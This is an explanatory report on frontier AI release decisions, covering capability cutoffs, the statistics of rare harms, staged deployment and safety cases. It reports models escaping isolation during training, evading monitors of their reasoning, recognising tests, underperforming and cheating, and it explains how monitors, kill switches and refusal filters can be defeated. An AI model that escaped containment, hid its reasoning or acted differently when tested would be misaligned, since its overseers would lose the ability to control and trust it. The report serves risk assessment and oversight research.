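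On that mixed evidence, Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections that it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explained that the company had not established that the model needed them. The company's policy at the time required the stricter protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 clearly below the threshold and released it under the ordinary protections.

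A company might adopt such a rule because of the relative harm of the two possible errors. If a wrong release does 100 times as much harm as a needless hold, protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 101, so the company may skip it only when it is about 99% sure that the model is safe. At a ratio of 4.8 to 1, it could skip protection with 83% confidence. Written questions and small trials could not have supported 99% confidence that Opus 4 was safe.

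ASL-3 was also a mild restriction. Customers could still use the model, but filters blocked a narrow class of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters would also block some harmless questions from legitimate users. Anthropic paid people who found ways around the filters and put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. A lower chance of danger is enough to justify a less burdensome protection. Anthropic also kept the option of relaxing the measures if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

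OpenAI applied the same reasoning when it placed tighter controls on Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company could not rule out a Critical rating.

A company that assumes every new model has crossed a threshold has less reason to find out whether it has. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the corresponding protections are already in place. That is a reasonable use of testers' time as long as the protections work, but if they fail, the company will know less about the harm people could do with the model.

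### Evidence from a laboratory and a simulated network

Two studies published in 2026 used harder proxies than written questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. Together, the tasks stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

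The results on individual tasks looked less reassuring. The group with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial shows that strong written answers do not translate directly into success at the lab bench, which is a reason not to assume that a model that doubles scores on a planning exercise also doubles the real danger. The trial does not establish where the cutoff belongs. Its results are compatible with anything from a model that hinders novices to one that more than doubles their chances of success, and too few participants finished the whole sequence to reveal a modest effect on completion. Participants also used models from mid-2025,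 which developers have since replaced several times.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, built a simulated company network in which a full cyberattack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compares how far a series of models got with the same computing budget. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run, on a larger budget, reached step 22. Mythos Preview later completed the whole attack in most of its attempts.

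Counting steps lets testers see a model improving before it completes an attack, which a pass-or-fail test would not show. But the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, even allowing for different budgets, suggests that a safety buffer would have to be wide, because an alert set at 15 steps might not have triggered before a model finished all 32.

The simulation is easier than a real attack in some respects. No defenders fight back, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The attack also begins from a fixed point of entry, so the simulation doesn't test how an intruder would get in. Anterola and colleagues regard it as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out long attacks unaided, but not as an estimate of how often criminals would succeed. A developer could reasonably apply stricter safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack, but it would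 need evidence about real networks and attackers to estimate how much harm to expect.

### How hard the testers try

Every score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities. When Folkerts and colleagues raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%, and a user needs no special skill to increase the budget. A cutoff is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the elicitation effort used to produce the score. If a model scores 55 on a small budget and 70 on a large one, the testers' choice of budget determines whether it reaches a cutoff of 60.

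Even when a version of a model is built not to refuse, its test scores may understate what it can do. Anthropic reports that the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. On one virology task in 2025, the finished models, which included safeguards, scored higher than the versions without them.

When a model tries each question several times, the developer has to choose between its average score and its best score. On a set of questions about creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers out of 30 tries averaged 0.81. Anthropic used the lower figure because an attacker would have no way to tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is fair for biology, but it would fail for cyberattacks, where an attacker can run the program and see whether it works.

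Comparisons with people can mislead when the two sides have different resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, examined a test in which Anthropic compared the model with human specialists at designing RNA sequences. The specialists had two to three hours, while the model had a GPU, two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the specialists had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, a model that fell short of the human benchmark might have passed it with equal resources.

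A developer that treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, as OpenAI does, should set its cutoff below the score at which it expects danger, though how far below is guesswork. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. It expects outsiders to put more effort into misusing a model for weapons than it puts into testing, but it doesn't expect them to work harder than it does at speeding up AI research, so it also looks at how much its own research has accelerated.

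### When every new model passes

A cutoff stops being useful once every new model exceeds it. The virology questions with images reached that point by early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts' score of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 has since scored 58%. The usual remedy is a harder test, which takes time to build. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 complained that Anthropic had added no new automated tests for its upper biological threshold since at least May 2026.

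Anthropic has changed how it uses its old cutoffs. In 2025, a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks counted as ruling in a danger. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it marks a "notable" capability. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, but these scores did not affect the release because Anthropic already treats its models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons.

The more important decision now concerns CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, where expert opinion has taken over much of the role that the uplift multiple had in 2025. Specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert), a score no model has yet received. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable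 to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Anthropic also tested whether a model could let generalists do specialists' work. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this exercise. It still judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

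These ratings can capture qualities that a fixed set of questions misses. But one expert may give a 2 where another gives a 3, as the chemists showed, and Anthropic does not state what pattern of ratings would cross CB-2. With the 2025 cutoffs, readers could at least see what result would have changed the decision.

For models that do not push the frontier, Anthropic relies more on comparisons with earlier models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached its AI research threshold because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. It chose the biological protections for Claude Opus 5 partly because it judged that the model posed no more biological risk than Mythos 5. Such comparisons save a great deal of work, and they are sound if the older model was assessed correctly. They are riskier when a new model is only "comparable" to the last, because ten successive models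 could each be slightly better than the one before without any single step being large enough to prompt a full investigation. Anthropic recognised this danger in 2025, when it declined to treat a similar score on the creative biology questions as strong evidence of safety.

### Moving a cutoff after the results are in

Developers set cutoffs in advance so that the wish to release a model cannot influence the choice, but they do not always leave the cutoffs fixed. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Sometimes an update will be right, because a threshold that a harmless model reaches was set too low. But a company could also update a threshold because of commercial pressure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which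 reason was behind the change.

The change to CB-2 in May 2026 raised this suspicion. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the word "clarification" and called the change a weakening, because significant help no longer counts unless it can replace a world-leading specialist. The following month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the earlier, broader wording, that finding would probably have put Mythos 5 over the threshold.

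None of this proves that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. The company had already admitted in April that the old wording was faulty, and it restricted access to some of Mythos 5's biological abilities even though it judged the model to be below the new threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing which test results Anthropic had seen when it rewrote the threshold.

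A developer could remove much of this doubt by recording each cutoff, with a date, before testing begins, along with the kinds of evidence that would justify moving it. The developer doesn't have to publish everything. Anthropic keeps some of its biological cutoffs secret because they are sensitive, but it shares its full assessment with outside testers, who could later confirm whether and when a cutoff had moved.

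## What a clean test result shows about a rare harm

Besides the scored tests described so far, developers run trials that look for a harmful event, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon despite its safeguards. They often see none. A clean result is good evidence that such failures are not common, but it is much weaker evidence about rare failures, which a model that serves millions of people can produce every day.

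### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial has a chance *p* of producing a harmful event, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one tells testers nothing about the others. The chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a run of luck would have a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

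*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

When *n* trials produce no harmful events, statisticians use the rule of three, which treats 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate. Any higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful event.

A developer that runs 30,000 clean trials can put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 1 in 10,000. If the public uses the model in 10 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 1,000 harmful events a day. To lower the bound to one event a day, the developer would need 30 million clean trials.

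The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. A harmful event here is a dangerous answer, which in most cases would not lead to a catastrophe.

### How far a clean result should change a developer's mind

The rule of three limits the rate, but a developer at a release gate also needs to know how much less it should now suspect the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. An unsafe model does harm at rate *p*, and an acceptable one does harm at half that rate. After *n* clean trials:

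*likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ*

The developer multiplies its earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. If *p* is 1 in 100, each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 0.995, so 915 clean trials reduce them to a hundredth of their starting value. A developer that started with even odds would then be willing to release the model if it considered releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

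The table gives Kaur's sample sizes. An evidence factor of 100 means that the odds fall to a hundredth.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean trials for a 95% bound | Clean trials for an evidence factor of 10 | Clean trials for an evidence factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

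Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. The number also depends on which rates are being compared. It takes 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from a rate of 1 in 200, but only 459 to distinguish it from a rate of zero.

Public benchmarks are far smaller than the lower rows of the table require. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on AdvBench multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability to about 44%. One harmful answer in the same 520 would instead raise it to about 61%. As the harm gets rarer, a clean run of this size barely changes the odds, while a single failure comes close to doubling them.

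Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify safety below a certain rate. That conclusion depends on an assumed ceiling of 100,000 independent trials, and a large developer could run more. The paper is a preprint from a security company, APIsec, and its harm rates are assumptions. The formulas are elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and a reader can check them by hand.

### Why a sharper test needs fewer trials

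These sample sizes are large because even an unsafe model passes almost every prompt. If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, both will almost certainly pass the next prompt, so one pass barely helps the developer tell them apart.

Experts who adapt their attack to the model can do much better. Suppose a team with a week to attack a model breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an acceptable model had a 90% chance of surviving and an unsafe one only 10%. If three independent teams fail, the odds fall by a factor of 729. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match one team's week of attacks, if the unsafe model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000.

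If a testing team breaks nearly every model it attacks, its failure to break one is little evidence that the model is safe. If the team broke 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attack would reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Developers therefore need to know how often their testers succeed against both kinds of model, which they can't learn from the attack success rate on a single model. They also have to count a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is based on the last answer.

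The success rates in these examples are invented. To measure the real ones, a developer has to have its testers attack a reference model it knows can cause the harm. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers elicit the harm from them. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attack was weak.

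### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same limits with aircraft software. To show by testing alone that a program causes a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. It also considered running several separately written versions of a program, so that one could correct another's mistakes. That would help only if the versions failed independently, which testing could not establish either.

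Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that if someone starts without a strong opinion about a system and then sees it pass a long test without failing, they can give it roughly an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. A thousand hours without failure is therefore modest evidence that the system will run for another thousand, but almost no evidence that it will run for a billion.

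*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how many miles of testing driverless cars would need to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

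AI developers can collect trials much faster because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a failed test doesn't kill anyone. But a person or another AI model has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and a developer that replaces its model after a few months has to repeat most of the trials.

### Forecasting from the worst results

A developer can learn more from its trials by recording how close each one came to a failure. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal nine times and a dangerous answer the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated the chance that each request would produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest of these chances rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew, and used the ten highest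 to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of requests.

These invented numbers show how the forecast works. Among 100 requests, the worst has a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Among 1,000 requests, the worst has a 1 in 55 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halved as the number of requests grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be −2 for 10,000 requests and −1 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 14% and 37%. A developer that has seen nothing worse than a 1 in 55 chance should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

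Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Over a wider range of settings, their forecasts of the single worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high, 34% of the time.

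Schwarzer and Niekum got less encouraging results in a May 2026 follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which applied the method to prompts that real users had written and a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

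A forecast based on a small test can miss the worst failures when they come from rare kinds of input. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts came from an automated search for wordings that would defeat the model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The tester then extrapolates from ordinary prompts, but the worst failures come from the rare ones. A better forecasting formula can't solve this if the ordinary prompts hold no information about the rare ones.

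Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They trained small models so that the forecast from a test set matched the results in a larger set, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in one experiment. They have not tried this on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing a secret later in its reply.

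### Making rare failures common

Another approach, importance sampling, is to make failures more frequent on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily. They then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

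*weight = chance of the answer from the original model ÷ chance of the answer from the altered model*

Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to give each of them. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the original model's estimated rate is 0.05 in 500 attempts, or 1 in 10,000. Testing the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

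On five models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When they took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

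The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models unless the developer cooperates. Angell and colleagues used small models and single questions, without the long reasoning or the tools that newer systems use. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

Estimates become less reliable for still rarer events. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling to search for inputs that would make a model produce a particular word. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested such methods on very small models, with one to four layers, for events with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The search often found no input that worked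 and returned an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. Methods that worked on the model's internal activity avoided this, but one of them tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a developer most worried about underestimates may reasonably prefer that method.

A tester can also approach a rare event in stages, without seeing inside the model. The tester keeps the worst tenth of the results, generates variations on them, keeps the worst tenth of those, and so on. Four rounds reach events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and estimated the chance of extremely long, runaway answers from as few as 200 evaluations.

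This method suits answer length because testers can see an answer getting longer, but they would find it harder to grade how close a harmless answer comes to a usable weapon recipe. Eshra and colleagues also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict, before release, how a model will behave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and compared the counts with what happened after release.

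Their forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to reduce. Assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, though the simulation was better for most behaviours whose rate changed by half or more.

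This is probably the best evidence so far that a developer can forecast how a model will behave in ordinary use, but it does not extend to catastrophic harm. Williams and colleagues set their limit for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies, or 300 out of 10 million replies a day. They also left out traffic from businesses and from customers' software, which would include some attackers. They present the method as an addition to stress tests, which they still consider crucial for the rarest and worst cases.

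### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations start from assumptions about the trials. The rule of three requires them to be independent, but testers often write one prompt and then produce many variations on it. If a model refuses the original, it will probably refuse most of the variations. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by:

*1 + (m − 1) × r*

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 clean trials are then equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and found that almost no developer publishes the numbers needed to calculate it.

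Attackers cause a worse problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If one wording in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it, so the failure rate in testing no longer predicts the rate in use. Finding such a wording may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat safeguards. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the most successful of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance.

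An attacker can also succeed by repeating a request. If a request works on average once in 1,000 attempts, sending it 1,000 times gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to the model, which they name as a limitation. A developer can slow attackers down by blocking accounts that keep trying, which is one reason monitoring matters even when refusals look reliable.

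Tests also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real conversations and found that prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled what users wrote. The comparison covers only ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Without a reason to think that tests and use are alike, a clean result places no limit on the rate of harm in use.

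### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability by showing models transcripts from both tests and real use and asking which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may be better at this.

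Williams and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can generally recognise traditional safety tests. When the researchers replayed real conversations, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use. Developers therefore have good reason to test on real conversations where possible. But too few people send the most dangerous requests for developers to collect them from ordinary traffic, and invented requests are easier to recognise as tests.

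A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. If it does behave differently, more trials will not help. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 30,000 trials and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere. Only the other 3,000 trials then give any information about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises all 30,000, the developer has learned nothing about what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

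### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful calculation may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They split the true risk into two parts:

*risk = chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed*

Suppose a developer calculates that a release has a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that the risk is 1% if it does. The possibility of a mistake adds 10 in a million (0.001 × 0.01), so the total risk is about 11 in a million, or about eleven times what the developer calculated.

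More testing of the same kind would hardly reduce this total. Even if the developer ran enough trials to cut its calculated risk from 1 in a million to zero, 10 in a million would remain. Looking for mistakes would help far more, because reducing the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would bring the total down to about 2 in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake may also be optimistic for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the risk methods used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. They consider this assumption a poor fit for AI models, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that hide the error. Developers also make ordinary mistakes, such as Anthropic's 2025 cutoff for biological uplift, which apparently no group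 of participants could have reached. A company that claims a one-in-a-million risk is therefore also claiming to be almost certain that it has made no such error, and it needs separate evidence for that.

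## Holding or releasing a model at each stage

Because no test can rule out a rare catastrophe, developers usually release a model in steps. Each step gives more people access to the model or gives the model access to more systems, and some steps are much harder to reverse than others.

In November 2026, OpenAI described its safety measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI combines four protections: alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The mix differs at each stage, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

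The table divides external deployment into vetted access and general release, and adds the publication of a model's weights.

| Gate | Main evidence needed | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Barriers hold under attack, and monitors notice bad behaviour | Stop the run | Damage done by a model that gets out |
| Internal deployment | The model respects limits, and staff can monitor it | Withdraw it from staff | Leaked secrets |
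| Vetted users | Users are who they claim to be and have a legitimate need | Close their accounts | Help that users have already obtained |
| General release | Safeguards withstand determined misuse | Restrict or withdraw the model | The same, for far more users |
| Open weights | The model is safe enough even after users remove its safeguards | Almost nothing | Copies that other people hold |

### Training and use inside the company

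A model can do harm before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. Tests run just before release would come too late to prevent this.

Holding a model is easiest before training begins, when the company has spent little on it and nobody depends on it. For this reason, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers assess risks before the final training run. Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic said the delay was not a response to any safety incident.

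InfoCom also describes an OpenAI proposal for shared limits. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Better reasoning could therefore make a model more dangerous without changing its score.

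OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection. Restricted permissions limit what each task can reach, a virtual machine separates the task from the underlying computer, and a network boundary isolates the whole cluster. To test these barriers, the company has its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

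If the barriers fail, the company has to stop the model quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that controls whether a model can produce output. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Frontier research models also stop if the control system itself breaks down.

People may take much longer to order a stop than monitoring software takes to detect a problem. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the task for about two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

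A model can damage much more once it is deployed internally. OpenAI's staff use it for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and computing systems. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it gets around restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves, and checks how easily staff can monitor it. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not.

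### Release outside the company

Vetted access depends on evidence about users as well as the model. OpenAI's examples of this evidence include checking users' identities and testing whether someone it has banned can open new accounts. It runs separate vetted-access programmes for people who defend computer systems and for life scientists.

For general release, a developer has to expect some users to attack the safeguards. OpenAI runs further automated attacks, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews alerts from internal use. After release, its investigators can connect suspicious activity across several accounts, which a filter that checks each request separately would miss.

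Publishing the weights removes most of these protections, since the developer can no longer monitor use or close accounts. OpenAI treats publishing weights as a significant change that may require a new assessment, with tests that account for attackers training the model further. Evidence that a model is safe on the company's own servers therefore does not justify publishing its weights.

Google DeepMind's safety cases and Anthropic's fixed minimum protections depend on the capability threshold a model has reached.

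### How a developer judges its safeguards

When OpenAI matches safeguards to the routes to harm, it also decides how to measure each safeguard and what minimum result to require.

For the hypothetical model M, part of that work might look like this. The measures resemble examples in OpenAI's framework, but the minimums are invented.

| Route to harm | Safeguard | Measure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
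| A criminal asks M for help | Refusals | Share of disguised harmful requests that M refuses | 95% |
| The criminal gets past the refusals | Account monitoring | Share of misuse that monitors stop before the help is usable | 80% |
| M takes a harmful action nobody requested | Monitoring of M's actions | Share of staged harmful actions that monitors stop | 99% |
| A thief steals M's weights | Security controls | Result of simulated break-ins | No break-in reaches the weights |

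Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse M. Refusals stop 950, and monitoring stops 40 of the other 50, so 10 succeed. The developer can then estimate how much harm those 10 would do and add the risk from the other routes.

That calculation works only if monitoring stops the same share of the 50 difficult attempts as it did of the attempts in tests. A criminal who disguises an attack as ordinary programming may get past both the model's refusals and the monitor. If monitoring stopped only 20% of the attempts that got past refusals, 40 would succeed instead of 10. Testers therefore need to try the monitor on requests that the model has already failed to refuse.

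A high refusal rate can also hide weaknesses in longer conversations. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user may start with harmless questions and gradually change the context.

OpenAI used to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities on the model with safeguards in place. In 2025, it called that method flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. A low score on the old test might have meant only that the model refused those particular questions. An attacker who disguised their requests better could still have used the model's full abilities.

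### What a safety case adds

A safety case explains why a system is safe, which good test results do not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a case for letting 500 employees use M would not justify letting the public use it.

One assessment of OpenAI's models shows the kind of argument involved. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, will examine whether they could secretly work against their developer. It will assess four claims:

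- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Much depends on the fourth claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, a record of internal use with no known attempts is weaker evidence, because staff might have missed them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A reviewer who accepted that claim for the older model would have to examine it again for the newer one.

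OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that the company require safety cases (structured safety documents) before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Companies had mostly discussed safety cases as a condition of release, so this would move the gate much earlier. The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

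OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished model, since the model changes while the developer is relying on the case.

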